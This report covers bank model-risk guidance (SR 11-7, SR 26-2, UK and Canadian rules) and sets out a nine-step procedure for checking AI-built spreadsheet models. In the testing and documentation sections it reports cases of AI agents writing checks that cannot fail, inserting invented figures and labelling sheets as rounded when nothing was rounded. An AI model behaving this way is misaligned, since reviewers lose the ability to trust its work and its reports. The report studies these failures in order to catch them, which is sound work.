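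Conceptual soundness concerns how the developers designed and built the model. The validator of the car-loan model would ask whether past borrowers resemble current ones, whether the 50% loss rate still holds now that the bank finances more electric cars, and why the developers chose credit scores over other predictors. The 2011 guidance recommended changing the inputs slightly to see how the output changes. If unemployment rises slightly, an increase in the predicted default rate from 6% to 6.3% would be plausible, but a jump to 15% would probably mean something is wrong with the model.

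The validator might also compare the results with those of another model, such as one from a credit bureau. According to the 2011 guidance, a difference doesn't prove that the bank's model is wrong, because the other model may use different data, and a close match can give false comfort. For example, two models may agree but both be wrong because they leave out the last recession.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the $2 billion consists of 100,000 loans and the model predicts that 2% of them, or 2,000, will default in the first year. If the model were right and defaults were independent, the number would fall between about 1,913 and 2,087 in 19 years out of 20. The actual number is 2,300.

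The model may still be sound, because defaults aren't independent. A recession makes many people default at once. The validator can check whether the unemployment forecast caused the error by running the model again with the unemployment rate that actually occurred. If the model now predicts 2,280 defaults, it works and the forecast was wrong, but if it predicts 2,020, it is missing something else.

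Car loans last for years, so a bank that waited for final results would learn too late that its 6% forecast was wrong. The 2011 guidance therefore recommended early warning measures for long forecasts, in addition to the full comparison with final results. First-year defaults are one such measure.

In ongoing monitoring, banks look for changes that could make a good model inaccurate. For example, 10% of a bank's car loans might go to people who gave no proof of income. If these borrowers default on 15% of the money they owe and everyone else defaults on 5%, the overall default rate is the expected 6%. If the bank then relaxes its rules and the share without proof of income rises to 25%, the expected default rate rises to 7.5% and the expected loss to $75 million. A model that doesn't use proof of income will keep predicting $60 million. Someone who tracks the mix of loans can notice this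 months before the extra defaults occur.

The bank can also learn from how often people overrule the model. If finance managers add $10 million to the estimate every quarter and usually turn out to be right, the developers should probably revise the model.

### Lists, records and models from outside

All of this requires a bank to know which models it has, so most banks keep an inventory of the models they use or are developing. The entry for the car-loan model might list its owner, uses, known weaknesses and the other models that supply its inputs. If the bank finds a mistake in its unemployment forecast, it can use these entries to see quickly which estimates it has to redo.

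Documentation records what validators recommended, how the developers responded and which exceptions the bank allowed. If JPMorgan had put a name and a date next to each of its approval conditions, someone might have followed up on them.

Banks also buy models and data from other companies, which may refuse to reveal their code. The credit scores in the car-loan model could come from one of these vendors. Under SR 26-2, the bank should still learn how the scores work in general and check whether people with low scores default more often. Outcomes analysis is especially useful here because it requires only the scores and the results. The agencies have since proposed broader guidance on risks from outside suppliers, and in November they extended the public comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

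### What changed in 2026

Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), both from law firms that advise banks, compare the old and new guidance. The main differences are as follows.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | All; the FDIC set a threshold of $1 billion in assets when it joined in 2017 | Those with more than $30 billion in assets |
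| Definition of a model | Broad; includes methods based on mathematical theories | Only complex methods; excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Independence | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Ignoring the guidance | Unclear consequences | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
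| Vendors' models | Detailed expectations, including plans in case the vendor fails | Understand the model and monitor its results |

Regulators can't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against one that breaks the law or manages its models so poorly that its practices become unsafe.

The change on independence is smaller than it looks. In 2011 the agencies already described independence as a means to an end and wanted banks to judge it "by actions and outcomes". SR 26-2 still requires reviewers to be independent enough to stay objective, and it mentions conflicts of interest between model developers and validators. It gives little support for dissolving a validation group and letting developers approve their own work.

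Reducing unnecessary work was one of the main reasons for the change. Orrick reports that banks and examiners had applied the old guidance more strictly than intended, particularly at small banks. For example, SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model every year, but the review could just confirm that earlier validation was still good enough. Some readers thought it meant a full validation every year, and in 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require this of community banks.

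Concentrating on material models can also make a bank safer. Suppose a bank has 400 models, of which 40 are material, and its validators have 16,000 hours a year. An even split would give each model 40 hours. Spending only five hours on each of the other 360 models would leave 355 hours for each material one.

Not using a model can also be risky. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, credits SR 26-2 with recognising this. If a new fraud model would catch more theft than the old one, the bank loses money each month that validation delays the new one.

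The main worry is that banks now have more freedom to check too little. Each bank decides how material its own models are, and managers whose profits depend on a model have reason to call it unimportant. Before 2026, a validator with little authority could warn that examiners might object. That argument is now weaker, because the validator has to show that the practice is unsafe, not just that it departs from the guidance. It is too early to tell whether validators have lost influence as a result.

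Some politicians have similar concerns about bank supervision in general. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called in October 2026 for regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, out of concern that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing risks from AI.

### Is a credit model written by AI covered?

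SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The agencies considered both too new and fast-changing to include. The guidance's principles apply to other kinds of AI, such as a machine learning program that predicts defaults. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that banks have to sort out many of their concerns about AI themselves.

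The agencies don't directly address what happens when an AI system writes an ordinary credit model. Suppose an analyst asks Claude for the car-loan model, and Claude writes a program that predicts defaults from credit scores and unemployment. The finished program runs without Claude.

SR 26-2 probably covers the program. Its definition of a model depends on what the model does and which theories it applies, not on who wrote it. A footnote excludes models that are themselves generative or agentic AI, but it also confirms that the principles apply to traditional statistical models. If AI authorship excluded a model, a bank could avoid the guidance by having AI rewrite its code, which the agencies are very unlikely to have intended.

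The same reasoning gives tentative answers for other cases.

| Use of AI | Does SR 26-2 probably cover it? |
|---|---|
| An AI system writes a statistical credit model, which then runs alone | Yes |
| An AI system scores the text of loan applications, and a statistical model uses the scores | The statistical model, yes; the AI system, no |
| An agent rebuilds the statistical model every month | Each month's model, yes; the agent, no |
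| An AI system decides by itself who gets a loan | No |
| An AI system writes a spreadsheet that only adds up repayments | No |

The second and third cases are the most awkward. A validator who tests the statistical model has to test its inputs, including the scores from the AI system, so the exclusion doesn't spare the bank much work. If an agent changes the model every month, a validation from January may be out of date by February. The bank would need to validate how the agent builds models as well as the latest model, and SR 26-2 contains no specific advice on how to do that.

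### Newer guidance on AI

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they planned to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

The OCC did, however, publish a framework for its own examiners on 4 November 2026. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for what most people call AI, following a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) confirms in a footnote that the April guidance applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is mainly for AI that is either. It also discloses that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that a person reviewed and approved the text.

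Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises how examiners may approach model risk. Some existing principles may be useful for generative AI, but banks may have to adapt how often they test a system and how independent the testers are. An AI system can give different answers to the same question, and its supplier can change it at any time. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, but it indicates what examiners may ask.

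Examiners can judge a use of AI by the harm it could do, how much it does on its own and how closely people supervise it. The technology's sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple program that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced system that only helps staff with drafts.

This principle is sensible, but it could mislead a bank that uses AI to build models. The bank might rate the use of Claude to write the car-loan model as low risk because Claude is only helping with a draft, but the finished model would affect $2 billion of loans. The low rating is safe only if somebody validates the model as thoroughly as one written by a person.

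Regulators have also begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June, citing Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that an association of state regulators has published questions and risk categories that its members may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of which are too small for SR 26-2 to be very relevant to them. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners can use some of their existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

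### Britain and Canada

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority supervises banks in Britain. Its equivalent of SR 26-2, known as SS1/23, came out in May 2023 and took effect a year later. Its five principles cover model identification, governance, development, independent validation and what to do when a model performs poorly.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2022 proposal, *Model risk management principles for banks*, would have covered every British bank and building society, with lighter expectations for the simplest. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the final version applies only to firms that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, though the regulator thinks others may find it useful.

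Britain's proposal covered AI in modelling techniques such as machine learning. The regulator expected AI to magnify existing risks because it is fast, hard to interpret and can keep changing as it learns. But the proposal dates from June 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and it is better suited to a machine learning model that predicts defaults than to an AI system that writes reports.

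Canada's Guideline E-23 is broader still, because it covers insurers as well as banks and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. The country's financial regulator published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027.

A Canadian bank that uses an AI system to estimate credit losses will therefore have guidance that applies directly, while a US bank has to work out its own. The difference matters much less for the AI-written car-loan model because it is a statistical model, which all three countries' guidance would probably cover at a bank within their scope.

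The British proposal also asked each bank to make one senior executive accountable for its whole system of managing model risk, while SR 26-2 only recommends clear roles and responsibilities. A named executive might help a validator whose objections the head of car lending ignores, because the validator could take them to that executive.

### What validation costs

There is little public information on what validation costs. The US agencies wanted to reduce the burden on banks, but neither SR 26-2 nor the letter and bulletin that accompanied it contains an estimate of that burden. The law firm Orrick describes "substantial compliance investment" under the old guidance but gives no figure. Law firms also earn money by advising banks on such rules, so they have some interest in making the rules sound demanding.

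When the Prudential Regulation Authority published its final policy, it expected its amendments to make compliance cheaper in some areas. There seem to be no reliable public figures for the hours a validation takes, the number of validators per developer or the length of the backlog. Banks presumably know their own numbers but have little reason to publish them. Anyone who quotes a typical cost should therefore say where it comes from, especially if they sell validation services or software.

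The closest figures for validation time come from the professional spreadsheet audits, which took between 25 and 250 hours each. A bank's validator also has to examine data, question assumptions and compare predictions with outcomes. For the car-loan model, 200 hours is a plausible guess, though the real number could easily be several times larger. At $150 an hour, 200 hours would cost $30,000.

Whether validation is worth that much depends on what a mistake would cost. If the bank expects to lose 3% of the money it lends but actually loses 3.5%, the interest it charges won't cover the extra $10 million in losses. Validation pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a mistake by at least 0.3 percentage points.

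That seems likely. Auditors estimated that 5% of spreadsheets contain a serious error, and inspectors in experiments found 60% of the errors in spreadsheets. If the same percentages hold for banks' models, and the bank acts on what its validators find, validation lowers the chance of a serious error by three percentage points. The expected benefit is then $300,000, ten times the cost.

If the bank lends only $5 million in a trial, the same mistake costs $25,000, so a $30,000 validation would lose money even if it were certain to find the error. This is the strongest argument for judging models by materiality. A shorter check might still be worthwhile, and the bank should do a full validation before it expands the trial.

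### What happens when models arrive faster

Validation limits the speedup from AI just as other checking does. If the car-loan model takes 400 hours to build by hand and 200 to validate, cutting the building time to 100 hours only halves the total time.

The bank has a bigger problem if it uses the 300 hours it saves to build more models. Five validators who each work 1,600 hours a year can validate 40 models. If the developers used to produce 40 models a year and now produce 80, the validators will be a year behind by the end of the first year. The bank can hire more validators, check each model less thoroughly or let finished models wait.

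SR 26-2 sets no fixed schedule for checking models, so the bank can more easily check less. Checking less is a good solution if most of the new models are minor. If they are as important as the old ones, the bank would be taking more risk to use drafts that took little work to produce.

### Does validation reduce losses?

Regulators in several countries have encouraged validation for years, but there is little public evidence on how much money it saves. No published study appears to compare losses at similar banks that differed in how thoroughly they validated their models.

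There is better evidence that many banks managed their models badly. The Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed how British banks managed their stress-testing models in 2018 and found several areas that needed to improve. Some needed substantial improvement, including how well boards understood the models and how involved they were. The regulator also found poor practice when banks applied to use their own models for capital requirements. These findings don't show whether better practice would have prevented losses.

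Individual cases like JPMorgan's don't settle the question either, because we rarely hear about the models that validators rejected.

Comparing losses between heavily and lightly validated models would be a misleading way to judge validation, because banks spend the most time validating their riskiest models. Those models may lose more money than others even if validation works well.

A better test would use the dates when the guidance took effect. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7 in 2011, but the FDIC adopted it only in 2017, and mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets. Researchers could compare the loan-loss forecasts of FDIC-supervised banks just above and just below $1 billion, before and after 2017. If forecasts became more accurate at the larger banks but not at the smaller ones, that would suggest the guidance helped.

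The 2026 change allows a similar comparison around $30 billion, but the results will be harder to interpret. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the OCC already treats banks below that size as community banks. A difference might therefore come from lighter supervision in general. We would also learn little from a few calm years, because many weaknesses in credit models appear only in a recession.

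A bank can check how well its validators work before this research is done. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC suggested that validators could show their influence by citing cases where the bank changed a model because of their work. The bank could also record how much each change altered the result. If 50 validations led to no changes, either the models were excellent or the validators weren't finding much. To find out which, the bank could give the validators a model with a few deliberate errors and count how many they caught.

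## How should an AI-built quantitative model be checked before use?

A large bank can send its important models to specialist validators, but an analyst who makes a spreadsheet with an AI system usually has only a colleague or two to ask. Much of what banks do still applies. *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, explains that validators have long assumed a model gives the same output for the same inputs. An AI system breaks that assumption, but a finished spreadsheet normally satisfies it, even if AI wrote the formulas.

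A team can do most of the checking of an AI-built workbook once, before use, because the formulas stay the same until someone changes them. Proposals for controlling AI systems are therefore a poor guide to checking what those systems build. For example, Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, argues that testing generative AI before use is not enough and that banks should monitor its answers continuously, which makes sense for a chatbot that writes something new for each customer.

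An invented example shows how nine steps, adapted from the practices of banks, government analysts and spreadsheet inspectors, could work. A city council wants to know how much it would cost each year to give every primary school pupil a free lunch. An analyst would need 20 hours to build a spreadsheet with a five-year forecast for each school by hand. With an AI system, the analyst would spend 1.25 hours specifying the spreadsheet and waiting for the draft.

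### 1. Write down the purpose and an expected range

Before asking the AI for a draft model, the analyst writes down the question, who will use the answer and roughly what it should be. For example, if a city has 40,000 primary pupils and 80% of them eat a £3 lunch on 190 school days a year, the lunches cost about £18 million a year, so the analyst writes down a range of £15–22 million.

The draft gives £12.8 million. Every formula works, but the AI system took "cost" to mean additional cost and left out the 12,000 pupils who already get free lunches. The analyst notices because the number is outside the range; without a range, it might have looked reasonable.

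The Federal Reserve recommends that banks start with a clear statement of purpose. The Government Analysis Function wants the person who commissions an analysis to sign a specification that includes how much risk of error they will accept. These practices rely on analysts asking when they are unsure what a term such as "cost" means. An AI system may choose a meaning without mentioning it, so the specification has to be more detailed. In one test by Poeltl and colleagues, seven agents reported the balance of a capital account (933.6 million) when asked how much cash had moved (26.4 million).

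An expected range would have exposed that mistake, because the answer was 35 times too large, but a range can't expose small mistakes. The English schools forecast was only 0.62% too low, so any realistic range would have included it.

### 2. Decide how much depends on the model

The same lunch spreadsheet could belong in any of three tiers, depending on how councillors will use it. It belongs in the low tier if they want a rough figure for an informal discussion, the middle tier if they will use it to choose which of several schemes to study further, and the top tier if they will use it to set a budget.

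This is the banks' idea of materiality, but banks apply it to models that they list in an inventory and often use for years. A team that makes ten spreadsheets a week won't hold a meeting about each one. It needs a rule it can apply in a minute, such as asking how much time or money it would take to reverse a decision based on a wrong answer. If nobody knows, the higher tier is safer.

A model can also move up a tier without anyone editing it, for example when a councillor quotes the rough figure in a budget speech. Best Practice and Impact's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for UK government analysts, notes that ad hoc results often become part of the evidence for important policy decisions.

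### 3. Require a form that people can check

The request to the AI should ask for inputs on a separate sheet, live formulas, a source for each figure and a list of assumptions. In *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026) tested an older ChatGPT-based tool against similar requirements. In one case, the tool entered the daily cost of buying apples as fixed numbers instead of formulas. The numbers were right, but they wouldn't have changed if someone had entered a new price.

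*FrontierFinance* (2026) reports that the more capable GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also often replaced formulas with fixed values and occasionally put invented figures among valid ones. A checker can catch invented figures by requiring a source for each one, such as the page of a supplier's contract that gives a £3 lunch price.

*How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, lists other things to look for, including hidden sheets, links to other files, formulas that change partway across a forecast, and balance sheets that balance only because someone inserted the missing amount.

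The list of assumptions should state how much each one matters, as the Government Analysis Function recommends. Raising the share of pupils who eat the lunches from 80% to 90% adds £2.3 million a year, so the commissioner should check that assumption first. It is best to review the assumptions before anyone spends hours reading the formulas, in case the model was built for the wrong question.

These requirements come from good spreadsheet practice, where a tidy layout is some evidence that the builder took care, but it is much weaker evidence when the builder is an AI system. Poeltl and colleagues used a scoring scheme that gives a lot of credit for structure and format, so an agent could score about 50% by returning the starting workbook unchanged. Grossman and colleagues note that people with little training can confirm a spreadsheet's form, but that confirming its accuracy is much harder.

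### 4. Run automatic tests

Four kinds of test suit almost any model. The costs for each school should add up to the city's total. Units should match, so that nobody adds pounds to thousands of pounds. Extreme inputs should give sensible results, so if no pupils eat the lunches, the food should cost nothing. Results should also move in the right direction, so that a higher price per lunch raises the total. Limiting values to their possible range helps too. One agent that Poeltl and colleagues tested let the share of customers using a product exceed 100%, which made its market estimate about 50 times too large.

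Tests should include values right at a boundary. In *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) planted faults in a small credit-scoring program to show how banks could evaluate AI reviewers. One fault put customers who had used exactly 80% of their credit limit into the wrong group, which understated their chance of default by 4.6 percentage points. The program still rejected these customers, so a test that checked only decisions would have missed the fault. In a model where school kitchens need an extension once they serve more than 300 lunches a day, the analyst should test 299, 300 and 301.

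Programmers test their work this way, and banks vary a model's inputs for similar reasons. But a new spreadsheet usually has no known answer to compare with, as a programmer often does, and Panko considers this the most serious problem with testing spreadsheets by entering data. The four kinds of test avoid it by checking how numbers relate to one another, so they miss any mistake that doesn't change those relationships.

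Some checks can't fail. In one workbook, an agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. In another, the overall warning counted cells that displayed "FAIL", so a check that crashed with an error counted as a pass. People make similar mistakes. An early version of Ahmadi Achachlouei's evaluation passed all 41 of its checks even though one part never ran the program it was supposed to compare.

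The analyst should therefore write the most important tests before seeing the draft, then add errors to a copy of the workbook to see whether each test detects the kind of error it is meant to catch. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests running fixed formula checks on AI output before users see it and sending failures back to the AI system. This would save reviewers from opening drafts with obvious faults.

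### 5. Inspect the unique formulas and measure the inspector

If the lunch workbook has 150 unique formulas, one person reading 100 an hour can get through them all in an hour and a half. Panko cites a report that inspectors found 72% more errors in computer code when it came in smaller modules, so it is probably better to inspect one sheet at a time. If the AI system has written formulas too long to follow, the inspector should ask it to split each one into several short ones.

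To estimate how many errors the inspector misses, a colleague can plant ten errors in a copy of the workbook. If the inspector finds six of them and six real errors, the detection rate is about 60%, so there were probably about ten real errors, four of which the inspector missed.

That estimate is very rough. Finding six of ten planted errors is consistent with a true detection rate from 26% to 88%, which would leave between one and 17 real errors undetected. If the team combines results from several workbooks and the inspector has found 60 of 100 planted errors, the range of undetected errors narrows to between three and six.

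Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. The AI judge in Poeltl and colleagues' study missed 3.4% of the rule violations they had planted, but 11.1% of those that experts found in AI-built workbooks.

A reviewer who flags everything will catch every planted error, so Ahmadi Achachlouei also plants decoys, which are harmless differences that look odd. One of the scripted reviewers in the paper flagged nine of 14 decoys as faults, which a count of only the planted errors it found would have hidden. Planted errors can also be used for training. According to the Government Analysis Function, Britain's energy department trains analysts on a deliberately sabotaged model.

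Inspection comes from software companies, where the inspector can ask the programmer what a line is for. With an AI-built model, no one remembers why a formula is there, and the AI system may explain it incorrectly. The inspector should instead ask the person who wrote the specification what the formula is supposed to do.

### 6. Get an independent challenge and a second model

Someone who did not work on the draft should now look for what it assumes and what it leaves out. For example, they could ask whether the schools need more kitchen staff, and whether pupils who bring food from home will eat the council's lunches.

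The same person also builds a simple comparison model without seeing the draft. For the school lunches, one page is enough to cover pupils, lunches eaten, price, school days and wages for the whole city. Before comparing the two models' results, they should decide how large a difference they will accept, perhaps 10%, because almost any difference is easy to explain away once they have seen it.

Banks call the first part effective challenge and the second benchmarking. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) gives a good reason to do two calculations even when everyone agrees on the method. It studies programs that calculate how an investment strategy would have performed in the past, and uses the term "implementation risk" for cases where switching programs changes the reported result.

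Two models can still share a mistake. Ahmadi Achachlouei's credit-scoring program has two versions that use different software, but the paper warns that both could be wrong in the same way because they have the same author and specification. If the council's second analyst works from the same ambiguous request as the AI system, both may leave out the 12,000 pupils. The second analyst should ask the commissioner directly what they want to know and take the data from another source where possible.

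The analogy with banks is weakest on authority. A bank's validator should have the standing to get a model changed, but a junior colleague who doubts the council leader's favourite policy may lack that standing, so at the top tier someone from another department should do this step.

### 7. Compare the model with what happened

The council already pays for lunches for 12,000 pupils, so the analyst can test the model against last year's spending. The model estimates £5.5 million, but the council paid £6.3 million, about 15% more. Either the model's price is too low or more pupils eat the lunches than it assumes. If the same gap applied to all 40,000 pupils, the scheme would cost £21 million instead of £18 million.

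Comparing predictions with outcomes for each group, as well as in total, helps reveal errors. In one of Ahmadi Achachlouei's cases, a developer's note described the predictions as acceptable, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults and the model had predicted only 20. If another group had had 25 fewer defaults than predicted, the two errors would have cancelled out in the total.

Banks can compare predictions with the outcomes of thousands of loans, but the council will get only one result, after it has decided. The council also can't tell from last year's bill how pupils who have never had free lunches will behave. The analyst can still write down which early figure to check, such as the number of lunches served in the first month.

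### 8. Name an approver, the limits and an expiry date

A short note on the first sheet might read: "Approved by the head of finance for next year's budget, but not for setting individual schools' budgets. Expires when the new pupil numbers arrive." The Government Analysis Function calls this expiry date a "sunset date". The note should also list any checks the team skipped for lack of time. Banks similarly limit the use of models they haven't finished validating.

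The team should keep both the approved file and the prompts that produced it. Schnoor's *Augmenting Financial Modelling with AI* lists 100 questions to ask about a model, including one about a record of the prompts. But prompts alone can't recreate the model, because Grossman and colleagues got different spreadsheets when they repeated the same prompt.

At a bank, the person who approves a model is usually somewhat independent of the people who want to use it, but in a small team the approver may be the manager who needs the answer soon. *The Verification Shift* (2026), from the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, warns that reviewers rewarded mainly for speed will tend to rubber-stamp work. Putting the approver's name on the first sheet helps only if that person can refuse to sign and has something to lose from a mistake.

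### 9. Recheck after every change

After a change to the model, the analyst enters the old inputs again and checks that every result the change shouldn't affect is the same as before. Programmers call this regression testing. Panko recommends it for spreadsheets because the previous version supplies the right answers.

Updating the lunch price requires changing only one cell, but an AI system asked to do it may also rewrite other parts of the workbook. The analyst should therefore compare the old and new versions formula by formula. If 20 of the 150 unique formulas have changed, reading those takes about 12 minutes.

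Changing the dates may take longer. On one difficult task, 11 of 14 agents outside the researchers' own test software built models with a fixed timeline, so anyone forecasting a different period would have had to edit them by hand.

Whenever someone finds an error that an automatic test could have caught, the team should add that test. Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes the same for banks, so that they don't keep paying for AI reviews to find errors that a fixed rule could catch.

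### What the steps cost

The table breaks down the checking time for the AI-built lunch model by step. The numbers are invented, like the rest of the example. Step 9 is left out because it takes time only after a change.

| Minutes of checking | Low tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Purpose, range and tier | 5 | 20 | 45 |
| 3. Form, sources and assumptions | 15 | 50 | 120 |
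| 4. Automatic tests | 15 | 40 | 90 |
| 5. Formula inspection | – | 90 | 390 |
| 6. Challenge and comparison model | 20 | 75 | 270 |
| 7. Outcomes | – | 15 | 60 |
| 8. Approval | 5 | 10 | 45 |
| Total | 60 | 300 | 1,020 |

In the top tier, two people inspect the formulas at 50 an hour, and someone spends half an hour inserting deliberate errors. In the low tier, nobody reads every formula, and the comparison model is a few lines on paper.

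A hand-built version needs less checking because its author found every figure and chose every assumption while building it, and the 20 hours already include that work. In the middle tier, a colleague still needs 90 minutes to read the formulas, and the other checks take 30 minutes. In the top tier, inspection still takes 6.5 hours, the challenge and comparison model take 3 hours, and the other checks take 2.5 hours.

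| Hours | Low tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-built: draft + checking | 1.25 + 1 = 2.25 | 1.25 + 5 = 6.25 | 1.25 + 17 = 18.25 |
| Hand-built: draft + checking | 20 + 0 = 20 | 20 + 2 = 22 | 20 + 12 = 32 |
| Net saving | 17.75 (89%) | 15.75 (72%) | 13.75 (43%) |

Before checking is counted, AI saves 18.75 hours, or 94%, in every tier. In the top tier, counting checking time reduces the hours saved by just over a quarter and the percentage saved by more than half. The percentage falls so far mainly because both versions need a lot of checking that AI does not speed up.

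The low tier counts no checking time for the hand-built version because many teams don't check it. The Government Analysis Function would want someone to check it too, but adding an hour for this leaves the saving at 89%.

These figures all assume that nothing needs repair, which is optimistic. If the top-tier team discovers only after inspecting the formulas that the AI system misread the question, the team has to throw away the draft and about ten hours of checking, which uses up 11.25 of the 13.75 hours saved. If the commissioner spots the misreading in the list of assumptions at step 3, the team loses at most 3.25 hours. The quick checks should therefore come first. The second analyst can build the comparison model while the AI system is still drafting.

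### Too many drafts and too many forms

A reviewer with 34 free hours a week can check two top-tier models each week, but an AI system can draft that many in one morning. It is better to let the reviewers' hours limit how many top-tier models the team starts than to check each model less, which would make the tiers meaningless. It is also better to send back any draft that fails step 3 or 4 before a reviewer reads it. This slows the team somewhat, but unchecked budget models have little value.

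AI reviewers could relieve the shortage, though a bank that builds its own controlled system for this needs many models to recover the cost. Ahmadi Achachlouei calculates how many staff hours such a system has to save on each model:

(fixed cost / number of models + extra cost per model) / cost of a staff hour

With a fixed cost of $100,000, an extra $100 per model and staff time at $150 an hour, the system must save 67 hours per model to break even if the bank checks ten models, or 14 hours if it checks 50. In the lunch example, a top-tier check takes only 17 hours, so the bank would need at least 41 such models to recover its costs, even if the system did all the checking. This calculation doesn't apply to an analyst who pastes a formula into an ordinary chatbot, because the fixed cost is almost zero.

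Even an hour of checking may be too much for a throwaway model. If two people will look at a number once and nothing depends on it, comparing it with the expected range may be enough. But someone could find the file six months later and use it for something else, so every throwaway model should have an expiry date at the top, even if it has no other documentation. Adding the date takes seconds.

Too much paperwork can get in the way of careful checking. Schnoor's 100 questions are sensible, but at two minutes each they would take more than three hours, and many reviewers would probably stop thinking about their answers before the end. JPMorgan's reviewers wrote down sensible conditions for the bank's value-at-risk model, but nobody made sure that the traders' office met them. A team can guard against these problems by recording what reviewers found at each step and what changed as a result.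 If reviewers find no errors at a step in 30 models, not even planted ones, the team should change or drop that step.

### When the explanation is wrong

An AI system's explanation of how it built a model may not match what it did. Schnoor, who runs an organisation that accredits financial modellers, told ICAEW that he had asked an AI system to check for links to other files. It gave the wrong answer, then acknowledged missing the links when he pointed them out.

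Written documentation can be just as unreliable. In a workbook from Poeltl and colleagues' tests, an agent labelled sheets as rounded to the nearest cent, although none of the roughly 9,900 formulas rounded anything. People also misremember why they did things, but their notes take effort to write, so a long, careful description used to be a sign of long, careful work. That sign is less reliable now that an AI system can write ten pages on its method in a minute.

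A reviewer can check whether a formula is right without knowing how the AI system arrived at it. A spreadsheet is much easier to check than advice from a chatbot because every formula is there to read. Documentation that someone can test, such as a page number for a source, is worth requesting, and any other documentation can be short.

Reviewers should also read the draft's explanation last, because it can pass the drafter's mistakes on to them. One of Ahmadi Achachlouei's scripted reviewers accepted what the developer wrote without checking it, including all three false statements. *FinVerify* (2026), a proposal for checking the claims of financial agents, suggests stating what each claim must satisfy and what evidence would establish it, instead of having an AI system criticise its own work.

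### Which steps have evidence behind them

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, on AI-built models or any others. The evidence for individual steps is uneven.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and range | Professional guidance; no experiment on AI-built models |
| 2. Tiers | Bank practice; no measured effect on losses |
| 3. Checkable form | Tests show that AI systems often break such rules, not how much time following them saves reviewers |
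| 4. Automatic tests | Good at some kinds of error and blind to others, in tests on hand-built spreadsheets |
| 5. Inspection | Several experiments, nearly all on hand-built spreadsheets |
| 6. Challenge and second model | Bank practice; no measurement of how often the second model shares the first one's errors |
| 7. Outcomes | Standard for bank models; rarely possible for a one-off forecast |
| 8–9. Approval and rechecking | Professional guidance and experience from software |

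On step 3, Poeltl and colleagues gave every agent written house standards, but some agents still routinely broke them. Someone or something therefore has to confirm that the draft is in the checkable form requested.

Guidance is much easier to find than tests. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, describes risks, remedies and examples for auditors who use AI. *QA modelling guidance*, from DESNZ, the energy department, includes a checklist for new models. Breeden suggests giving an AI reviewer a list of statements that should be true of an acceptable answer, instead of asking whether the answer is ethical. This should also work for spreadsheets, with statements such as "every school in the city's list appears exactly once".

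Ahmadi Achachlouei has the most careful plan for testing AI reviewers but has not yet tested one. The paper uses five scripted reviewers to check whether the scoring works, four written to be bad in a known way and one to be ideal. Each of the four bad reviewers reported three of the five planted faults, so they tied on a simple count. The automatic tests had already reported those same three faults, so the four reviewers added nothing. Only the ideal reviewer found the other two.

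The paper's planned pilot would collect 24 reviews from a real AI system. Two people would score each review independently, and missing answers would count as failures. According to the paper, a pilot this small can't establish a 1% failure rate or show that the AI system saves money. It could still show whether an AI reviewer finds anything that ordinary tests miss, which would be useful to know before a bank spends $100,000.

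### When to check less

As AI systems improve, checks for implementation mistakes should shrink first, because such mistakes already cause few of the strongest agents' wrong results. If they become even rarer and AI reviewers do most of the reading, a person might spend two hours on steps 3 to 5 in the top tier instead of ten. The AI-built model would then take 10.25 hours in total.

The same AI reviewers could read a hand-built workbook. If they cut its inspection from six and a half hours to one, the hand-built version would take 26.5 hours, and the net saving would rise from 43% to 61%. Comparing the new AI-built total with the old hand-built total of 32 hours would give 68%, which is too high because it counts faster checking as a saving from AI drafting.

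Low-tier models are the right place to start relaxing checks, because a team can collect enough clean audits there within a reasonable time and a mistake does little harm. A team that starts with budget models because they take the longest to check will save more hours, but it may not find out for years whether that was right.

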